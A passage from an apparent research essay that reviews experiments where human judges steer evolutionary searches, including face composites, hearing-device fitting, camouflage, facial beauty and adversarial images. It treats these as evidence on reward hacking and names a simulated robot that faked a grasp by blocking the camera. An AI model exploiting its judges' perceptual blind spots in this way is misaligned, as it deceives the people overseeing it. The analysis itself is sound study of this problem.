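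The search could also exploit a perceptual shortcut more directly, though on a small scale. When the program changes the shape of a face, it slightly distorts the hair, ears and neck too. A maker could therefore prefer one shape to another because the outline looked right, even if the eyes were wrong.

The three experiments can't separate these explanations. Frowd and colleagues report no ratings from the makers and did not test composites from different rounds, so we can't compare the makers' satisfaction with the naming rate as the search went on. The makers went through the selection procedure only twice, so the poor results with visible hair occurred without extreme optimization. Hair seems to have weakened selection from the start, which is different from overoptimization.

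EvoFIT's developers removed a visual cue from the picture, and people chose better. They did not replace the witnesses, train them or collect more of their judgements. Whatever the mechanism, this shows that a judge's bias depends partly on the display. OpenAI also changed the display when its simulated robot only seemed to grasp an object, but by adding visual cues to the scene.

Hiding a cue works only if someone knows which cue is causing trouble and can separate it from what the judge is assessing. EvoFIT's developers could confirm which cue it was only because they had the naming test. Hair is easy to separate because the witness can add it at the end, when it helps other people recognise the face. A confident tone in a written answer is much harder to hide without rewriting the answer.

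Later changes to EvoFIT follow the same approach. *'Co-evolving' a new way to catch criminals* (Frowd, Skelton and colleagues, 2025) reports that operators now ask witnesses to concentrate on the area around the eyes, and that the developers have also adjusted how many faces a witness sees. Frowd, Bruce and colleagues restricted the candidates by building the face model from photographs that matched a few distinctive features the witness had described, which raised naming from 35 to 54 percent.

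### What the police results add

Real investigations provide a different outside check. *Catching even more offenders with EvoFIT facial composites* (Frowd, Pitchford and colleagues, 2012) reports that Humberside Police used EvoFIT in 35 investigations in 2010. The composites led directly to the identification of a suspect in 21 of them (60 percent), four times the rate of the force's previous system. Six of those 21 cases ended in a conviction, or 17 percent of all the investigations.

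Earlier figures were lower. *Catching more offenders with EvoFIT facial composites* (Frowd, Hancock and colleagues, 2011) describes four police audits in which composites led to an arrest in 25.4 percent of cases. The rate was 38.5 percent in forces that used a newer interview, in which witnesses described the face in less detail before evolving it. The rising figures therefore reflect changes in interviewing as well as in the program.

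The police forces carried out these trials, but EvoFIT's developers were closely involved and wrote the reports. With only 35 cases, the true Humberside rate could be anywhere between about 44 and 74 percent, allowing for chance alone. The comparison with the previous system was also not randomised, so the cases, the interviews or the publicity effort may have differed.

A named suspect doesn't prove that the composite was a good likeness either. In the third laboratory experiment, football fans who were shown the faces that depicted nobody still gave a name 35 percent of the time. Derbyshire Police received a name in 44 percent of their EvoFIT cases but made an arrest in 19.3 percent, and the developers acknowledge that some of the names were probably wrong. Someone who already suspects a neighbour may call the police after seeing a poor picture, and even a good picture may not produce a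 name if nobody who knows the offender sees it. A conviction is better evidence that the police had the right person, but it also depends on the other evidence they find. In EvoFIT's first real success, in Blackpool in 2007, for example, officers recovered the victim's stolen property from the suspect's home.

*Giving Crime the 'evo'* points out that the arrest rate in three of the audits, 23.4 percent, is similar to the laboratory naming rate of 24.5 percent. The match means little, because the laboratory figure is the chance that one person who knows the face will name it, whereas a police appeal may reach dozens of such people and needs only one to call. The developers based their estimate of 5,000 identifications and 1,500 convictions to date on the field trials, so it isn't separate evidence. The best evidence about the live judge is still the laboratory work, because the researchers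 knew whose face each composite was supposed to show.

### Settings chosen by ear

Audiologists usually adjust a hearing aid by measuring how well the user detects pure tones and bands of noise. *IEC fitting* (Takagi and Ohsaki, 2000) proposed that users instead evolve the settings themselves while listening to everyday sounds. *Interactive Evolutionary Computation-Based Hearing Aid Fitting* (Takagi and Ohsaki, 2007) tested the idea with human subjects and a hearing-aid simulator. For speech, the evolved settings gave significantly better intelligibility, as well as better sound quality, than either conventional fitting or no processing, so improving what users liked also improved what they could understand.

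However, the method sometimes produced uncomfortable sounds. In *Improved Interactive EC Fitting Based on Fitness Prediction Using Sound Volume Preference*, Ohsaki (2012) attributes them partly to fluctuations in users' evaluations and partly to the random changes that evolution makes. Both can occur even if users have no consistent bias for the search to exploit.

Başkent, Eiler and Edwards (2007), in *Using Genetic Algorithms with Subjective Input from Human Subjects*, designed a sharper test by using a problem whose best answer they knew. They distorted recorded speech by reducing its detail, shifting its frequencies, and squeezing or stretching their range. This gave 4,845 possible settings, and speech was clearest at or near the least distorted one. Nine people with normal hearing compared pairs of sentences and chose the one in each pair that seemed more intelligible. They made 15 comparisons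 per round, and a run took eight rounds and about 25 minutes on average.

The researchers then measured how many words each person could repeat. On average, settings from the evolved runs scored about 3 percentage points below the least distorted setting, but the difference was not statistically significant. A few runs went clearly wrong. One listener scored 100 percent with the least distorted setting and with the results of two runs, but 84 percent with the result of a third. Another run stopped after three rounds because the search had offered only poor settings and the listener kept ranking the same ones highest. Every listener found at least one good setting in their first two runs.

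Başkent and colleagues also checked whether the listeners' preferences matched their scores. When the listeners compared the winners of their own three runs, most preferred the settings they scored best with, but two did not. The researchers then started a further run from each person's earlier winners, optimizing further against the same judge. The average score stayed high, at 92 percent, and only one listener did clearly worse than with the least distorted setting. That listener was one of the two whose preferences had disagreed with their scores. A consistent bias would produce this pattern, but with only nine listeners, chance might too.

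This is good evidence that people can steer a search by perceived intelligibility without losing real intelligibility. But the conditions were favourable. The listeners were young, the distortions were easy to hear, and the researchers asked about the same quality that they later measured. A range of settings also worked about equally well, so the search didn't have to distinguish the best settings from good ones.

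### Preference and understanding in cochlear implants

A cochlear implant is harder to adjust. It lets deaf people hear by stimulating the auditory nerve through a row of electrodes in the inner ear. For each electrode, a specialist sets the weakest and strongest stimulation it will deliver, and the usual advice is to use every working electrode over as wide a range as possible. In *Interactive evolution for cochlear implants fitting* (2007), Legrand, Bourgeois-Republique and colleagues evolved these limits for patients who were getting poor results.

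For the first patient, whose implant was ten years old, they scored each setting by the number of words he recognised out of 78, plus up to 22 points for comfort, so most of the score measured his hearing rather than his opinion. An expert's best setting for his new sound processor scored 48.5. After 66 evaluations over four runs, evolution found one that scored 91.5.

That setting relied mainly on three of his 12 working electrodes. When the researchers switched on two more in a simplified version of the setting, the score fell from 82 to 58.5. Some working electrodes had apparently been making speech harder for him to understand, a finding that conflicted with standard practice.

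The test used a set of ten sentences, so he might have learned them over the 89 evaluations in all five runs. He might also have had a lucky day when he tried the evolved setting. The researchers tested both settings again after a month in which he used his old device. The evolved setting scored 86.2 and the expert's 41.8. Neither explanation accounts for the gap, because memorising the sentences would have raised both scores, and after a lucky day the evolved setting's score should have fallen more than the expert's, but it fell slightly less.

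A few hours after the 91.5 result, he said that the new setting worked poorly in noise and that he still preferred his old device, which had scored 53. He had worn that device for ten years, and familiarity may have made it feel better than it was. But his complaint about noise could also have been correct, since the word test took place in quiet conditions. According to *Results on the fitting of Cochlear Implants* (Collet, 2007), he later chose to go home with the evolved setting, which became comfortable after a while. A judge relying on first impressions of comfort would have rejected a setting that greatly improved the man's understanding of speech.

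Two other patients could recognise hardly any words in the sentences. Legrand and colleagues therefore scored these patients' settings on comfort and on how well the patients could tell sounds apart and recognise consonants. For part of the work with Patient C, they used only the consonant score. The patients then went home for two weeks with an evolved setting and the specialist's setting stored in the device, and both preferred the evolved one.

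| Patient and setting | Sounds told apart, of 7 | Consonants recognised | Words recognised from a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, evolved (preferred) | 3 | 33% | 7 |
| B, specialist's | 5 | 27% | 10 |
| C, evolved (preferred) | 3 | 52% | 1 |
| C, specialist's | 4 | 37% | 2 |

The preferred settings did better on consonants, which had counted most in the selection, and worse on words, which had not counted at all. Reward hacking would produce the same pattern, but the differences in word scores are tiny, and little selection had taken place. The longer tests tired the patients after six or seven settings, and Legrand and colleagues say that the procedure was closer to random search than to evolution. They also warn that patients often unconsciously try to give the answers their specialist hopes for. On a retest, Patient B recognised two of 17 consonants with either setting.

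## Experiments in which search works against human perception

The witnesses who evolved faces and the patients who evolved hearing-device settings all wanted the search to succeed. In camouflage experiments, the person works against the search by looking for hidden patterns. The computer breeds new patterns from the ones the person misses, so the patterns improve only by becoming harder for the person to see.

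### Breeding patterns that people overlook

In *Interactive Evolution of Camouflage* (Reynolds, 2011), the user played a predator. The screen showed ten textured "prey" on a background image, and the user clicked on the five that stood out most. The software replaced those five with offspring made by recombining and mutating the survivors' genes. Each prey's genes were a small program that drew its texture, such as spots filled with stripes. A run took about 2,000 of these steps, or 10,000 clicks.

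There are 252 ways to pick five items from ten, so each step of the camouflage run conveys at most 8 bits of selection, and the whole run at most 16,000 bits. A person who picks one picture in 16 for 20 generations conveys at most 80 bits. This comparison overstates the camouflage run's advantage, because each step replaces only a few prey. In *evo_camo_game* (Reynolds, 2021), a version rebuilt for a human player, each screen shows three disks and the player clicks on the most conspicuous one. The default population is 120, so a full run of 2,000 to 3,000 clicks replaces it only 17 to 25 times. That is close to the 10 or 20 generations after which Takagi estimates that people usually tire. A player can keep going for thousands of clicks because each one takes only a glance.

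The selection pressure is also mild. Reynolds (2023) explains in *Coevolution of Camouflage* that his programs remove the worst candidates instead of breeding only from the best. A pattern survives as long as something else on the screen is easier to see.

At the start of a run, the textures are random and look nothing like the background photograph. Reynolds suggests that new players try 200 or 300 clicks and see whether the disks have begun to resemble the background. He gets the best results with backgrounds of many small, similar things, such as leaves or pebbles, where a disk with the right colours and grain passes for a few more of them.

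Biologists call this background matching. They distinguish it from disruptive coloration, in which bold patches create false edges on an animal's body. People find objects largely by their outlines, and the false edges make the real outline hard to pick out. In *Defeating Crypsis* (Troscianko, Lown and colleagues, 2013), people searched for hidden targets on a touch screen, and disruptive patterns concealed them best.

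### How long people take to find them

*CamoEvo* (Hancock and Troscianko, 2022) measured how long people took to find hidden targets. Nine volunteers each bred a population of 24 triangular targets for 15 generations, on photographs of leaf litter, scrubland or spring vegetation. Each screen contained one target, and the volunteer had 15 seconds to find and click it. The third of the population that took longest to find survived and bred.

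Detection times rose significantly on all three backgrounds, at a similar rate on leaf litter and scrubland and about a third as fast on vegetation. On every background, the targets' average colour and brightness became more like those of their surroundings. Their outlines also became less distinct, according to a measure that compares the false edges in a pattern with the real edge of the target. Variation in colour and brightness within a target mostly did not become more like the background's, so the volunteers had selected for only some parts of good camouflage.

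The same volunteer judged all 15 generations, so practice should have made later targets quicker to find, and the patterns may have improved more than the times suggest. Tiredness would have had the opposite effect, and the experiment had no unselected population to compare with. But neither practice nor tiredness could affect measurements of the patterns themselves, such as the colour of a triangle, so those measurements are good evidence that the selection worked.

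Each volunteer looked at a target 360 times and saw about 250 different patterns. This is within the 400 or so pictures a person can judge before tiring. A blind search can therefore find weak points in human vision without tiring the volunteers, at least when it selects directly for those weak points.

### When the judge learns

In *Adapting genetic algorithms for artificial evolution of visual patterns* (Briolat, Hancock and Troscianko, 2024), 12 volunteers searched for targets on photographs of gravel, four to a screen, for 16 generations. For comparison, the researchers also ran 12 populations in which survivors were chosen at random.

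Half of the volunteers began with patterns in colours close to those of the gravel. Their targets came to match the gravel's colour and brightness better, while the randomly selected ones drifted slightly away. The first target on each screen also took longer to find as the generations passed. The other volunteers followed the same procedure but began with a much wider range of colours. Some of their populations became better hidden and others more conspicuous, and overall the results did not differ reliably from chance. Briolat and colleagues think these volunteers learned to spot the targets faster than the targets could improve.

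People can learn to recognise a trick, so a live judge may have a defence that a fixed reward model lacks. Hancock and Troscianko point out that researchers can counter this learning by using a new observer for each generation. Someone who wants to resist deception should therefore prefer an experienced judge to a series of new ones.

But the volunteers knew that every screen contained targets, so when time ran out they knew they had missed one. A person who approves a false answer because it sounds right usually doesn't find out, so they can't learn from the mistake.

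The bigger limitation is that these experiments rewarded only concealment, so they provide little evidence about how often a search for something useful would end up deceiving its judge. There is still reason to expect some of the same pressure wherever people judge quality by looking for faults. Suppose half of all candidates have a fault and the judge spots and rejects nine in ten of those. Only about 9 percent of the survivors are then faulty, which is a great improvement, but their faults are the ones the judge finds hardest to see. If the next generation inherits those faults, the judge will find them hard to see there too.

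### Faces beyond the average

In *Is Beauty in the Eye of the Beholder?* (Johnston and Franklin, 1993), people evolved the most beautiful female face they could. They weren't trying to trick human perception, but the resulting faces had fuller lips and a shorter lower part than the average woman's face.

*Do You Love This Face?* (Lemley, 2000) describes a larger version that Victor Johnston, a psychologist at New Mexico State University, later ran on the web. It began with 16 random computer-generated faces of white women. Visitors rated each face from one to nine, and the program bred new faces from them in proportion to their ratings. After 10,000 people had taken part, the winning face had exaggerated female proportions. Johnston also made such a face directly, by averaging 16 women's faces and enlarging the differences between that average and a man's face. The eyes grew, the nose narrowed,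 the lips filled out and the jaw shrank, all by a few millimetres.

In biology, a supernormal stimulus is an exaggerated cue that draws a stronger response than the natural one. The classic example comes from Niko Tinbergen's study of herring gull chicks, which get food by pecking at the red spot on a parent's bill. Tinbergen found that chicks pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a realistic model of a gull's head.

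Johnston interprets the evolved face in a similar way. Oestrogen makes the lips fuller at puberty, while testosterone lengthens the jaw, so full lips and a small jaw are signs of fertility. On his account, the breeding program strengthened the signs that people respond to. Because the faces were only images, these signs did not indicate actual fertility.

Whether this counts as reward hacking depends on what the judges wanted. They wanted a beautiful face and got one, so by that standard it doesn't. It would be different if someone bred faces to learn what a healthy person looks like. *Facial attractiveness* (Thornhill and Gangestad, 1999) notes that people credit attractive faces with better health. Yet a large study it cites found no relationship between teenagers' attractiveness and their health years later, and another found only a weak one. Thornhill and Gangestad still think the preference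 evolved as a guide to health, because modern medicine may have weakened a link that once existed. If they are right, attractiveness has become a worse measure of health even though people's taste in faces hasn't changed.

People at least seem to like the faces they evolved when they see them again. In *Computer Graphic Control over Human Face and Head Appearance* (Rowland, 1998), six people each rated 36 three-dimensional heads, based on scans of Japanese women, in each of six generations. Each person then saw their six favourites from every generation together and rated them again. Heads from the last two generations got higher ratings than those from the first three. A lucky first rating could not have caused this, because every head received a new one. But the judges had the same tastes both times, so the test could not reveal a shared or lasting bias. Rowland also found that the evolved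 faces were not average and that the six people partly agreed on which features they preferred.

The exaggeration probably has a limit. The psychologist Judith Langlois had found that faces made by averaging many photographs were more attractive than most of the individual faces. She told Lemley that if extremes were beautiful, people with tiny jaws would be the most beautiful of all. *The Evolutionary Psychology of Facial Beauty* (Rhodes, 2006) combined the results of many studies and found support for both views. Average faces are more attractive than most, but not the most attractive possible. Attractiveness had an association of 0.40 with averageness in unaltered faces and 0.64 with femininity in women's faces, where 1 would be perfect.

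This makes beauty fairly safe to select for. If people's liking peaks a little beyond the average face and then falls, further breeding won't keep making faces more extreme. The disasters predicted in theory happen only if errors keep growing as candidates become stranger.

### Preferences too faint to notice

Langlois also objected to how other researchers had measured the appeal of exaggerated faces. Rowland recounts that the psychologist David Perrett and his colleagues made three female faces with the same skin texture. One had the average shape of a whole group of women, one had the average shape of the most attractive quarter, and one exaggerated the difference between them. People preferred the attractive quarter's shape to the group's, and the exaggerated shape to both. Langlois attributed this to people having to choose one face over another. When her team ran the same kind of test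 but had people rate each face from one to five, the difference was no longer significant, and people said the two faces looked like twins.

That may be a fair criticism of a theory of beauty, but many selection procedures use forced choice, including the comparisons of robot clips that Christiano and colleagues collected. Forced choice can pick up preferences that the judges would hardly notice in themselves.

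Small changes to a photograph can influence how people label it when they see it only briefly. Image-recognition programs are known to have a similar weakness, and can mislabel a picture after small changes to its pixels. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, computed changes that misled several programs at once, altering each pixel by at most 32 steps on a 255-step scale. They then showed people the altered pictures for about a fifteenth of a second and asked them to choose between two labels, such as cat and dog. The changes made people more likely to choose the label that the researchers had aimed for.

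*Subtle Adversarial Image Manipulations Influence Both Human and Machine Perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) found that altered images can influence people's choices even when there is no time limit on viewing. People saw two altered versions of the same photograph and chose, for example, which looked more like a cat, although the photograph showed something else. They chose the version altered towards "cat" slightly but reliably more often than chance would predict, even when no pixel had changed by more than two steps.

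Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo produced larger effects in *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs* (2023) by computing the changes with networks they had trained to resist this kind of manipulation. Small changes often made people see a different object, and the researchers could choose which one. Changes of the same size computed with ordinary networks had little effect on people.

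In all of these searches, programs calculated the changes using image-recognition networks as a stand-in for human vision, with no guidance from human choices. The results therefore show that the weaknesses exist and that a good enough model of the viewer can find them. Random mutation would have much more trouble finding them, because it would have to produce a precise pattern across thousands of pixels by chance.

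Selection can spread a feature that some candidates already have, even if judges prefer it only slightly and may never notice that they do. Suppose a tenth of the candidates have some irrelevant feature, and people choose a candidate with it over one without it 52 percent of the time. If the program pairs candidates at random and breeds from the winners, about 20 percent of candidates would have the feature after 20 generations, and about 86 percent after 100.

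This calculation assumes a very large population. With 20 pictures on a screen, only two would have the feature at the start. Chance would usually outweigh this small advantage, and the feature would be several times more likely to die out than to take over. The noise and small scale that make a single person's breeding run inefficient also protect it from the judge's weakest biases, a protection that a system collecting millions of choices doesn't have.

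### Appearances that pass for the real thing

Rowland also used the method on shampoo bottles. People rated computer-drawn bottles on how well they suited certain marketing ideas, such as "leave your hair shiny and healthy looking". The program bred new bottles from the ratings for three generations. People who had not taken part in the breeding tended to associate the resulting bottles with the same ideas.

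A bottle's shape and colour don't affect how well the shampoo works, so the search raised people's opinion of the shampoo's quality without changing that quality. The experiment also shows that a new panel of judges can repeat the old panel's mistake. The new panel was independent of the selection, but it shared the old panel's assumptions about what good shampoo looks like, so its agreement was not evidence about the shampoo. Rowland proposed a further test in which people would use identical shampoo from different bottles for a week. Any consistent difference in their opinions would have to come from the bottle.

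Christiano and colleagues wanted a simulated robot to grasp an object, but it faked the grasp by putting its hand between the object and the camera. Unlike the camouflage experiments, theirs did not reward people's failure to see. The goal was also separate from the viewers' opinion, which was not true of the beauty experiments, because a simulator records exactly where the hand and the object are.

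A reward model, rather than live judges, supplied the reward for many more attempts than people watched. Training could therefore pursue the fake grasp more thoroughly than people could have by hand, but the mistake came from the human viewers. The hair that spoiled witnesses' choices was the same on every face, whereas a hidden gap between hand and ball could win votes for one candidate over another.

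Whether a search with only live judges would have gone wrong in the same way depends on how often fake and real grasps turn up. To fake a grasp, the robot only has to move its hand into the line of sight. For a real one, it also has to reach the right distance, close its fingers and hold on. Suppose that one random attempt in 50 looks like a grasp but isn't, and one in 2,000 is a real grasp. Among 16 attempts, there is a 28 percent chance of at least one fake and a 0.8 percent chance of at least one real grasp. A judge who can't tell them apart will almost always see a fake first and choose it as the basis for later attempts.

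Small searches are fairly safe from tricks that turn up once in a thousand candidates, as in the example in the theory section, but not from tricks that are easier to produce than what they imitate. The robot example doesn't show how common these easier tricks are in practice, because OpenAI described a single case and didn't report how many training runs ended in a real grasp.

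## Experiments on tired judges and small populations

User fatigue is the decline in a judge's willingness or reliability as they make more judgements. In his 2001 survey, Takagi called it the biggest remaining problem of interactive evolution. Fatigue keeps searches short and populations small, which leaves little chance of finding the judge's mistakes. But a tired judge may also make more mistakes, so fatigue could make exploitation either harder or easier.

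### Where the limit of 20 generations comes from

Boschetti and Takagi, in *Visualization of EC Landscape to Accelerate EC Conversion*, said that fatigue limits both the number of generations and the size of the population, and they put population size in the same range of 10 or 20 that Takagi gave for generations. Takagi's survey also gives more practical reasons for small populations. Only so many pictures fit on a screen, and people have to judge sounds and film clips one after another and can't remember many of them.

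These numbers describe common practice and don't come from an experiment on fatigue, but later researchers built them into their designs. Quiroz, Louis and colleagues, in *Reducing User Fatigue in Interactive Genetic Algorithms by Evaluation of Population Subsets*, ended their simulated searches after 20 rounds, citing Takagi's survey. Gong, Yao and Yuan (2009), in *Interactive Genetic Algorithms with Individual Fitness not Assigned by Human*, wrote a program for breeding outfits that shows eight at a time and stops after at most 16 generations. A user therefore sees at most 128 of the 262,144 possible outfits, and the limit makes it impossible to tell how long people would have continued.

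The number of generations is also a poor measure of the judges' effort, because a person can judge a camouflaged disk at a glance but may need a long listening test to judge a cochlear-implant setting.

### Chance in a population of ten

In a small population, chance strongly affects which features survive. Suppose that one of ten candidates has a new feature that makes no difference to the judge, and that each of the ten offspring inherits from a parent drawn at random. The feature has a 35 percent chance of being inherited by no offspring and a 10 percent chance of eventually spreading to the whole population. Biologists call such random change genetic drift.

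If the judge likes the feature enough to make a candidate with it 2 percent more likely to become a parent, the feature's chance of taking over rises only from 10 to about 12 percent. That chance is about 20 percent with a 10 percent advantage, and nearly 80 percent if the feature doubles a candidate's chance of becoming a parent. As a rough rule, luck decides the outcome unless the population size multiplied by the advantage is greater than one. With ten candidates, that means an advantage of more than 10 percent.

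The same 2 percent advantage matters far more in a population of 1,000, where a feature that starts in a single candidate is about 40 times as likely to take over as one that makes no difference, compared with 1.2 times in a population of ten.

Small populations also lose variety quickly. One way to measure variety is the chance that two candidates differ in a particular gene. With ten candidates and no new mutations, that chance falls by a tenth each generation even if the judge picks at random, so 12 percent of the original variety remains after 20 generations. If the judge breeds from only two favourites, the chance halves each generation, and about 3 percent remains after five. Mutation supplies new variants, but most of them start in a single candidate and can be lost in the same way.

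This filtering depends on how strongly a feature affects the judge, not on whether the judge is right to like it. Drift therefore removes slight improvements as readily as features that exploit a slight bias, while features that exploit a strong bias survive.

### A large population behind a small screen

Quiroz and colleagues tried to avoid drift without giving people more work. They kept a population of 100 but showed the user only nine candidates at a time. The user picked a favourite, and the program scored all the others by how closely their genes matched it. The researchers measured progress on a task with a known answer, in which candidates were strings of 100 ones and zeros and more ones were better. A simulated user picked the string with the most ones.

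After 20 picks, the best string had 70 ones on average. An ordinary search with ten strings did about equally well, but its simulated user had to rate all ten in each of 20 generations. Quiroz and colleagues count this as a tenfold saving, from 200 ratings to 20 picks. However, a real user would have to look at nine candidates before each pick, or 180 in all, which is almost as many as the 200 in the ordinary search. Many IEC programs also already ask people only to pick, not to rate.

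The results improved when the program bred several generations between picks. With one pick every five generations, and still 20 picks in total, the best strings had between 75 and 77 ones. Between picks, the program selected for resemblance to the last favourite. With real designs, this would also spread any features of the favourite that the person disliked or hadn't noticed.

Quiroz and colleagues then made the simulated user unreliable by adding a random error to each count of ones. For comparison, the number of ones in a random string has a standard deviation of 5.

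| Standard deviation of the user's error | Top nine shown, pick every generation | Top nine shown, pick every fifth generation | Random nine shown, pick every fifth generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0 | 76.3 | 77.2 |
| 1 | 68.1 | 70.9 | 75.3 |
| 2 | 63.8 | 67.0 | 72.2 |
| 5 | 61.1 | 60.4 | 64.8 |

The best of nine random strings has about 57 ones, so a user with the largest error made little progress. Smaller errors did much less damage when the screen showed nine strings chosen at random instead of the nine with the highest scores. The highest-scoring strings all resemble the last pick, so after a mistaken pick the user has few ways to correct it on the next screen.

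These simulations show how fast a search is and how sensitive it is to noise. They provide no evidence about reward hacking, because a string can't contain a trick that makes it look consistently better than it is.

### What fatigue does to a judge

Fatigue can make people stop early, judge less consistently, or rely more on cues that are easy to see. The evidence for these effects is uneven.

In *Deep Interactive Evolution* (Bontrager, Lin and colleagues, 2018), 16 volunteers tried to recreate a photograph of a face by breeding pictures, choosing from 20 on each screen for at least 10 generations. Most did about the minimum, and the average was 12.7 generations. The volunteers then saw all the faces they had selected, in shuffled order, and chose the best. On average, that face had appeared 79 percent of the way through the run, so some people may have stopped while their faces were still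 improving.

Fatigue isn't the only possible reason. The volunteers rated their success with the faces at only 2.2 out of 5, so some may have given up on a target they couldn't reach. Success could also be the reason. Pallez, Collard and colleagues (2007), in *Eye-Tracking Evolutionary Algorithm to minimize user fatigue in IEC*, point out that a user who spends less and less time on each generation may be bored or may be closing in on a very good result.

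The evidence on noisier verdicts is less direct. *User Fatigue in Interactive Evolutionary Computation* argues that a tired user probably misleads the search, because the search can find what the user likes best only if the user's evaluations stay consistent with their preferences. Takagi reports that researchers measured how much people's evaluations fluctuate and added those fluctuations to a simulated search, with little effect. The simulations by Quiroz and colleagues show that larger errors can do serious damage, but the amount of error stayed constant from the first pick to the last. To find out whether fatigue causes such errors, researchers could show people the same candidates early and late in a session and count how often the verdicts change.

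None of these experiments tested whether tired people rely more on easily seen cues. Bontrager and colleagues found that more than half of their volunteers broke the target down into separate traits, such as hairstyle, sex and profile, and collected pictures with those traits. With faces, people usually matched only a few characteristics. But the volunteers described this as their general strategy, so it isn't evidence that they changed their approach as they tired. A test would need to compare how fresh and tired judges choose between candidates when an obvious cue favors one and real quality favors another.

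### Showing witnesses fewer faces

EvoFIT normally shows witnesses four screens of 18 faces for each choice of shapes or textures. Jackson suspected that this overwhelms the witness's working memory. In *Optimising EvoFIT by Reducing the Number of Faces Shown during Composite Construction* (2023), she tested in five experiments whether showing fewer faces would give better results.

In each of the first two experiments, 40 people saw a photograph of an England footballer and evolved his face a day later, using one to four screens for each choice. Football fans tried to name the resulting composites. Other people, who didn't know the players, rated the composites' likeness to the photographs from one to seven.

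| Faces shown for each choice | Experiment 1: correct names (%) | Experiment 1: likeness | Experiment 2: correct names (%) | Experiment 2: likeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 36 | 3.25 | 14 | 3.21 |
| 36 | 32 | 2.89 | 9 | 2.73 |
| 54 | 19 | 3.14 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 72 | 18 | 3.00 | 19 | 2.77 |

The naming rates from the first experiment seem to support Jackson's idea, but they are weak evidence. The makers had worked alone online, without an interview, and the composites were poor. Fans named fewer than 4 percent of them before seeing the players' photographs, and the table gives the rates from afterward. Jackson stopped the naming test early, with six fans per condition, and did no significance test.

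In the second experiment, a researcher interviewed the makers and guided them by video call. Composites made from 72 faces received the most correct names, significantly more than those made from 36 or 54 but not significantly more than those made from 18. Yet the likeness ratings again favoured 18 faces. The two outside measures may have disagreed because an error that bothers someone comparing two pictures doesn't always stop a fan from recognising the player.

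Later experiments gave more support to showing fewer faces. In the third experiment, Jackson added an interview technique that had improved EvoFIT composites in earlier research, and correct naming rose steadily as the number of faces fell. The fourth varied shapes and textures separately. Showing 36 shapes instead of 72 significantly increased correct naming, while the number of textures made no reliable difference.

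The fifth experiment used actors from *Emmerdale*, a British soap opera. Viewers named 64 percent of the composites when the makers had seen 18 shapes and 18 textures, and 43 percent when the makers had seen 36 of each. The rate was 60 percent with 18 shapes and 36 textures, and 53 percent with 36 shapes and 18 textures. Again, only the number of shapes had a significant effect. The likeness ratings did not differ significantly this time.

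Each condition had only ten composites, each made by a different person, so a few unusually good or bad makers could have affected the results. On balance, the experiments suggest that people can do at least as well with far fewer faces, but the second experiment gives clear reason not to treat this as settled.

This is surprising if human selection works like selection by a formula. A maker who keeps six faces out of 18 selects the best third, while one who keeps six out of 72 selects the best twelfth. The stronger selection should produce the better likeness, unless seeing more faces makes the maker a worse judge. In Jackson's explanation, the extra faces leave less working memory for remembering the target and making decisions. The wrong faces might also alter the memory itself. Bontrager and colleagues warn that a picture-breeding program might bias a crime victim's recollection in this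 way.

In the fifth experiment, composites made with 36 shapes were better likenesses after the selection rounds than those made with 18. The 18-shape composites overtook them only when the makers adjusted the finished face with EvoFIT's other controls. More choice may therefore have helped people select a face but left them less able to adjust it afterward. However, the first experiment showed no such advantage for fewer faces in the later stages, and in the third the number of faces made little difference to how likeness developed.

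Jackson's results don't establish overoptimization, which would require the makers to become more satisfied as the composites became less recognisable. A drop in naming could also come from a judge who chooses less well.

### Making each judgement easier

Another approach is to keep the same number of candidates but make judging less tiring. Coarse rating scales have the best evidence behind them. Takagi points out that nobody can reliably tell a picture worth 62 points from one worth 63, and that trying is tiring. In tests with people, scales of five or seven levels significantly reduced fatigue. These scales discard information, which slows the search, but in simulations the loss became significant only after several tens or hundreds of generations, and few people get that far.

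A coarse rating scale may also protect slightly against exploitation. A picture that a judge finds irresistible gets a five, like every other very good picture, so the program breeds from it no more than from the others. This protection disappears if the judge has to pick a single favourite.

Paired comparisons replace ratings with a choice between two candidates. In *Paired Comparisons-based Interactive Differential Evolution*, Takagi and Pallez (2009) proposed comparing each new candidate with only one existing candidate. They tested the method on simulated users with a population of 16. On the simplest of four tasks, it became significantly better than the alternatives after about 10 generations. On the other three, this took about 40 generations, longer than most people would continue. Takagi and Pallez considered the reduction in fatigue obvious and left tests with people for later.

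Quiroz and colleagues describe a hearing-aid system in which real users compared settings in pairs through a knockout tournament. Users needed about as many generations as with ordinary ratings, but said that comparing pairs was easier. However, a tournament among 100 candidates takes 99 comparisons, and Takagi notes that it gives a reliable result only for the winner. A good candidate that meets the eventual winner in the first round is eliminated immediately.

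Pallez and colleagues proposed replacing deliberate verdicts with eye-tracking, and treating the candidates that people look at longest and most often as the best. They didn't yet have an eye-tracker, so users in their test moved a mouse to wherever they were looking on a screen of eight colours. The colours became brighter over the first nine generations, as intended, but users could also click on their favourite, which greatly increased its score. Pallez and colleagues estimated that eye-tracking would at least double the number of generations people could complete, but gave no measurements to support this.

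Gong and colleagues also used time, but in almost the opposite way. They assumed that the quickest choices reflect the strongest opinions. Users of their program sort outfits into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones, and the outfit a user accepts first gets the highest score, while the one they reject first gets the lowest.

Both methods again require a program to infer what the person thinks, which live judging was supposed to make unnecessary. People may stare at a picture because it is puzzling or ugly, and may quickly choose an outfit because its colour stands out. A search that rewards long looks could produce pictures that hold people's attention but don't please them.

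People can also help by doing more than judging. In one face-drawing system that Takagi describes, users could lock a feature they liked, such as the eyes, so breeding no longer changed it. Each step took 30 percent longer, but the whole search took less time and the result was significantly closer to the target face.

Boschetti and Takagi instead showed users a map of the candidates, coloured by score, and let them point to a promising area. In one test, five people using the map with 20 candidates did as well as an ordinary search with 100 to 1,000. On a problem in geophysics, the map-assisted search won all eight comparisons. A formula scored the candidates in both tests, so the users guided the search but did not judge the candidates. The map might help less with human ratings, which would be noisier.

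A faster search isn't necessarily less tiring for human judges. Takagi reports that one method for speeding up evolutionary search worked significantly better on seven standard test problems but did not significantly reduce fatigue when people used it to draw faces.

### Breeding pictures with an image generator

If people can make only a few hundred judgements, another solution is to give them better candidates from the start. Bontrager and colleagues did this with a generative adversarial network, an early kind of AI image generator. One neural network produces pictures, a second is trained to distinguish them from real photographs, and both improve during training. Once trained, the first network turns a list of 20 numbers into a picture, and similar lists usually give similar pictures.

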